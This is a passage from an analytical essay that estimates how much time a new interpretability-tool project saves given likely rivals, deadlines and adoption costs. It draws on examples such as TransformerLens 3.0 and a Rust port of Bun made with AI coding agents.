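Anthropic's researchers had Garcon by 2021, but outsiders had to wait for TransformerLens. A planner who cares about the whole field would say the result arrived for everyone outside Anthropic when TransformerLens was publicly released. Nanda, who created TransformerLens and discloses that interest, argues in a comment on the funding site Manifund that open tools are especially valuable to people outside large organisations.

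Private tools still help outsiders if their owners describe them. Nanda could copy Garcon's interface because Anthropic had shown what a good one looked like. Goodfire explains how its system recorded activations for three billion tokens (short pieces of text) in one night, including how it moved the data off the GPUs without slowing the model down. Another team could save weeks by following that design, but would still have to write and test its own code.

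The public version may also need a different design. Garcon lets users run any code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model for safety. NDIF accepts only a restricted description of each experiment, so many users can share one copy. Sharing matters little to a company with plenty of hardware, but a public service could hardly afford a copy of a very large model for every user.

#### Most of the work is routine

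Developers who build a tool like one that already exists know it can work, but not how long it will take. TransformerLens 3.0 had a working proof of concept when Bryce Meyer, then its maintainer, asked donors on Manifund for $10,000 to fund two months of work towards a test version. The test version covered 90 per cent of what people did with the old library, and Meyer's team held back the full release until it covered the rest. Larson (2026) announced the release in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April 2026, after more than a year of work.

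An infrastructure project is closer to the model in which every team finishes within a known window than to a memoryless race, so a second team saves little time. New methods are less predictable. Before the 2023 papers, nobody could be sure that sparse autoencoders would find meaningful parts in a language model, so a second group had a better chance of succeeding long before the first.

#### A second tool often adds something

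Few of these tools are direct substitutes for one another. According to Poupart's comparison, NNsight can change activations in any PyTorch model but has no ready-made analysis methods, while the older library captum has more than 35 methods but no general way of changing activations. vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream, the main channel carrying information from one layer to the next. Lin's interp-engine works at 34 points in a model.

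A new service can also complement an existing one that does the same thing, by serving people the existing one excludes. In 2024, NDIF was open only to researchers and students with an American affiliation. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart, which was the first such service for researchers in Europe who couldn't use NDIF. Its pilot attracted growing use, though large downloads took a long time and some experiments were interrupted.

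Developers can also use overlapping tools to check each other's results. Lin's team compared interp-engine's results with those of other tools on more than 50 models, found several errors in the other tools and helped fix them.

But every library has to keep up with new models. Until version 3.0, the TransformerLens developers rewrote each new type of model inside the library and fell behind the field. If two libraries each do this for the same model and offer the same functions, one of them is duplicating effort. Version 3.0 instead puts a thin adapter around the original model, which reduces the work each library has to repeat.

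### An estimate with a three-year deadline

Suppose a group is considering building a tool that will be useful only if it arrives within 36 months, perhaps because researchers will have moved on by then to AI systems it can't handle. The group and its rivals would each need 24 months on average, and the race is memoryless. The deadline formula for problems of unknown difficulty then gives the time the group can expect to save.

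| Rivals | Months without the tool if the group stays out | Months without it if the group joins | Speed-up | Assumed odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 6.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 months | 60% |
| One | 18.6 | 11.4 | 7.2 months | 30% |
| None | 36.0 | 18.6 | 17.4 months | 10% |

With these odds, the average speed-up is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 7.2 + 0.1 × 17.4 = 4.6 months. The group will probably face four rivals and save little time, but 85 per cent of the expected benefit comes from the two cases with fewer rivals. A group that used the average number of rivals, 2.7, would calculate a speed-up of 2.3 months, half the correct figure.

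The odds are only illustrative, but they affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Raising the chance of no rivals from 10 to 20 per cent, and lowering the chance of four rivals to 50 per cent, would add 1.6 months to the average.

For outside researchers, only rivals that would release their tool count. If three of the four rivals are companies building for their own staff, outside researchers are waiting for one group, and the newcomer gets them a tool 7.2 months sooner instead of 1.2. If the newcomer counted the private projects as rivals, it would underestimate its contribution to these researchers by a factor of six.

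The same method works for a tool that partly overlaps with others. Suppose 80 per cent of its value comes from functions that four rivals are also building, and 20 per cent from a function that nobody else plans to offer. The weighted speed-up is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 17.4 = 4.4 months, and almost four-fifths of it comes from the function unique to this tool. The group could save nearly as much time by adding that function to somebody else's library, if the library's design allows it.

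#### If the work is routine

For a tool that any competent team can build in 18 to 30 months, the average build time is still 24 months, but one more group brings a much smaller speed-up: 12 days with four rivals, two months with one and 12 months with none. With the same odds for the number of rivals, the average speed-up falls from 4.6 months to 2.0. Nearly three-fifths of those 2.0 months comes from the 10 per cent chance that nobody else would build the tool.

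#### Copying and rivals' reactions

The next table returns to the memoryless race. It allows for copying, and for rivals that work less or drop out when they hear of the newcomer.

| Assumption | Four rivals | One rival | No rivals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying, no reaction | 1.2 | 7.2 | 17.4 | 4.6 months |
| 40% chance of copying | 0.7 | 4.3 | 17.4 | 3.5 months |
| Each rival's hazard rate falls by 10% | 0.8 | 6.7 | 17.4 | 4.2 months |
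| Both of these | 0.2 | 3.6 | 17.4 | 2.9 months |
| One rival leaves | 0 | 0 | 17.4 | 1.7 months |

Copying and discouragement do more harm together than separately. A newcomer that copies an existing approach adds nothing, but its rivals may not know that and may slow down anyway. If a pure copy causes a single rival to slow down by 10 per cent, the tool arrives 1.1 months later.

In the last row, the newcomer takes the place of an equally able rival whenever there is one. It still saves 1.7 months on average, because sometimes there is no rival to displace or copy. The displaced group may also do something useful elsewhere, which none of these figures include.

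### What AI coding agents change

The estimate assumes that each group takes about two years to build the tool. AI coding agents, which are language models that write and test software with little supervision, can greatly shorten this. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) reports that up to 64 agents working at once translated 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

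The task suited agents unusually well, because the goal was to reproduce an existing program and Bun already had tests that make more than a million checks. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks repeating this takes a motivated engineer who knows the code, very thorough tests and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. Starting from nothing can take longer. OpenAI reports that three engineers directing its coding agent took five months to build a new repository of about a million lines.

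Building interpretability tools involves both kinds of work. Adding a new model to TransformerLens resembles the Bun port, since developers can check whether the adapted model gives the same outputs as the original. Larson is working on a tool that would have Claude draft the adapters for new models. Designing something new gives agents less to check their work against. The vLLM-Lens team found that agents had trouble reasoning about vLLM's inner workings, though they could add functions to the finished tool fairly easily. Lin's team did build interp-engine from scratch with AI assistance, but they directed the AI carefully.

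#### Fewer months at stake, except where nobody else would build

Suppose agents cut the average time for every group from 24 months to three.

| Average building time | Four rivals | One rival | No rivals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 months | 7.2 months | 17.4 months | 4.6 months |
| 3 months | 5 days | 1.5 months | 33.0 months | 3.8 months |

The newcomer now saves less than a week if it has four rivals. If it has none, it saves almost twice as much time as before, because researchers get the tool early and can use it for most of the three years. Bun is an example of the second case. Sumner says of the year-long version of the project, "We never would've done that." He says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old program's bugs.

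But when tools are quick to build, someone else is also more likely to supply a useful one, since anyone who needs it can have it within months. If the chance of having no rivals falls from 10 per cent to 2, and the chance of having one rival rises from 30 per cent to 38, the average speed-up drops to 1.3 months. Groups still save a lot of time only when they build something whose usefulness others haven't noticed.

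#### The slower steps

The slowest step in producing a tool may be noticing that it is needed. Suppose a group takes 12 months on average to realise that a tool would be useful and then builds it in one month. If one such group already exists, adding a second still brings the tool forward by 5.4 months within the three-year deadline, even though either could build it in a month. Someone who published a clear description of the missing tool might save as much time without building anything.

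Testing also continues after the code is finished. Sumner's team merged the new version of Bun on 14 May, and by the time Sumner wrote about it in July, the team had found and fixed 19 errors introduced by the port. It published the first stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), on 20 August. Translating the code took about a tenth of the time from the start of the project to that release, although the team probably spent part of the summer on the version's many other new features.

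Researchers then have to adopt the tool. If they need six months to learn it and move their experiments over, a group has only 30 months to build it, and the original estimate falls from 4.6 months to 3.8. Adoption may take longer when an older tool is well established. One supporter of TransformerLens counted more than 500 public code repositories that rely on it, and their owners would have to change working code to switch. Agents can help change the code, but researchers still need to check that it gives the same results.

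Finally, somebody has to maintain the tool. In the Manifund proposal, the estimated cost of having Meyer manage TransformerLens for the rest of 2025 was $30,000. Meyer later stepped back, and Larson took over in February 2026. If nobody had taken over, the tool would gradually have become less useful as new models came out and other software changed. A funder could therefore save users more time by maintaining a popular library than by paying for another one that does much the same. Agents should make maintenance cheaper, but a person still has to decide which changes to accept and find out why a result is wrong.

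### What a builder can find out first

The number of rivals is the most valuable thing to know, and a builder can often find many of them through public code. The TransformerLens developers worked on version 3.0 in a public branch and released test versions. NNsight's developers posted their planned speed improvements publicly, which let the vLLM-Lens team test them before release. Private projects are harder to find, but a company that won't describe its tool may still say whether it plans to release it.

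Suppose the group in the main estimate could instead work on another project that would save three months of equal value. If it didn't find out how many rivals it had, it would build the tool and save 4.6 months on average. If it found out first, it could switch to the other project when there were four rivals and build the tool otherwise. The average would then rise to 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 7.2 + 0.1 × 17.4 = 5.7 months. Finding out adds about a month to the average saving, so it would be sensible to spend a week or two on it.

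A builder can learn how hard the work is from a prototype. Sumner originally planned only a week-long test of whether the model could port Bun, but decided to go ahead with the port after a few days, when much of the test suite was already passing. A prototype also shows whether the main difficulty is writing the code or deciding what it should do.

Potential users can say which functions they need, whether an existing tool would be enough with one added feature, and how soon they would switch to a new one. Their answers help estimate how much the new tool would overlap with others and how long adoption would take. People may not use the tools they say they would, so a trial with a few research groups is better evidence than a survey.

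The deadline is harder to estimate because it depends on how quickly AI systems and research methods change, but a builder can repeat the calculation for several dates. In the main estimate, shortening the deadline from three years to 18 months reduces the average speed-up from 4.6 months to 2.1, so a project that looks worthwhile with the longer deadline may not be worthwhile with the shorter one.

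Rivals' reactions are the hardest to predict from outside, but a builder can talk to the other groups. They may agree to divide up the functions, or one group may join another's project. But if the only rival stops because of the newcomer's plans and the newcomer then gives up without telling anyone, researchers may wait for a tool that nobody is building.
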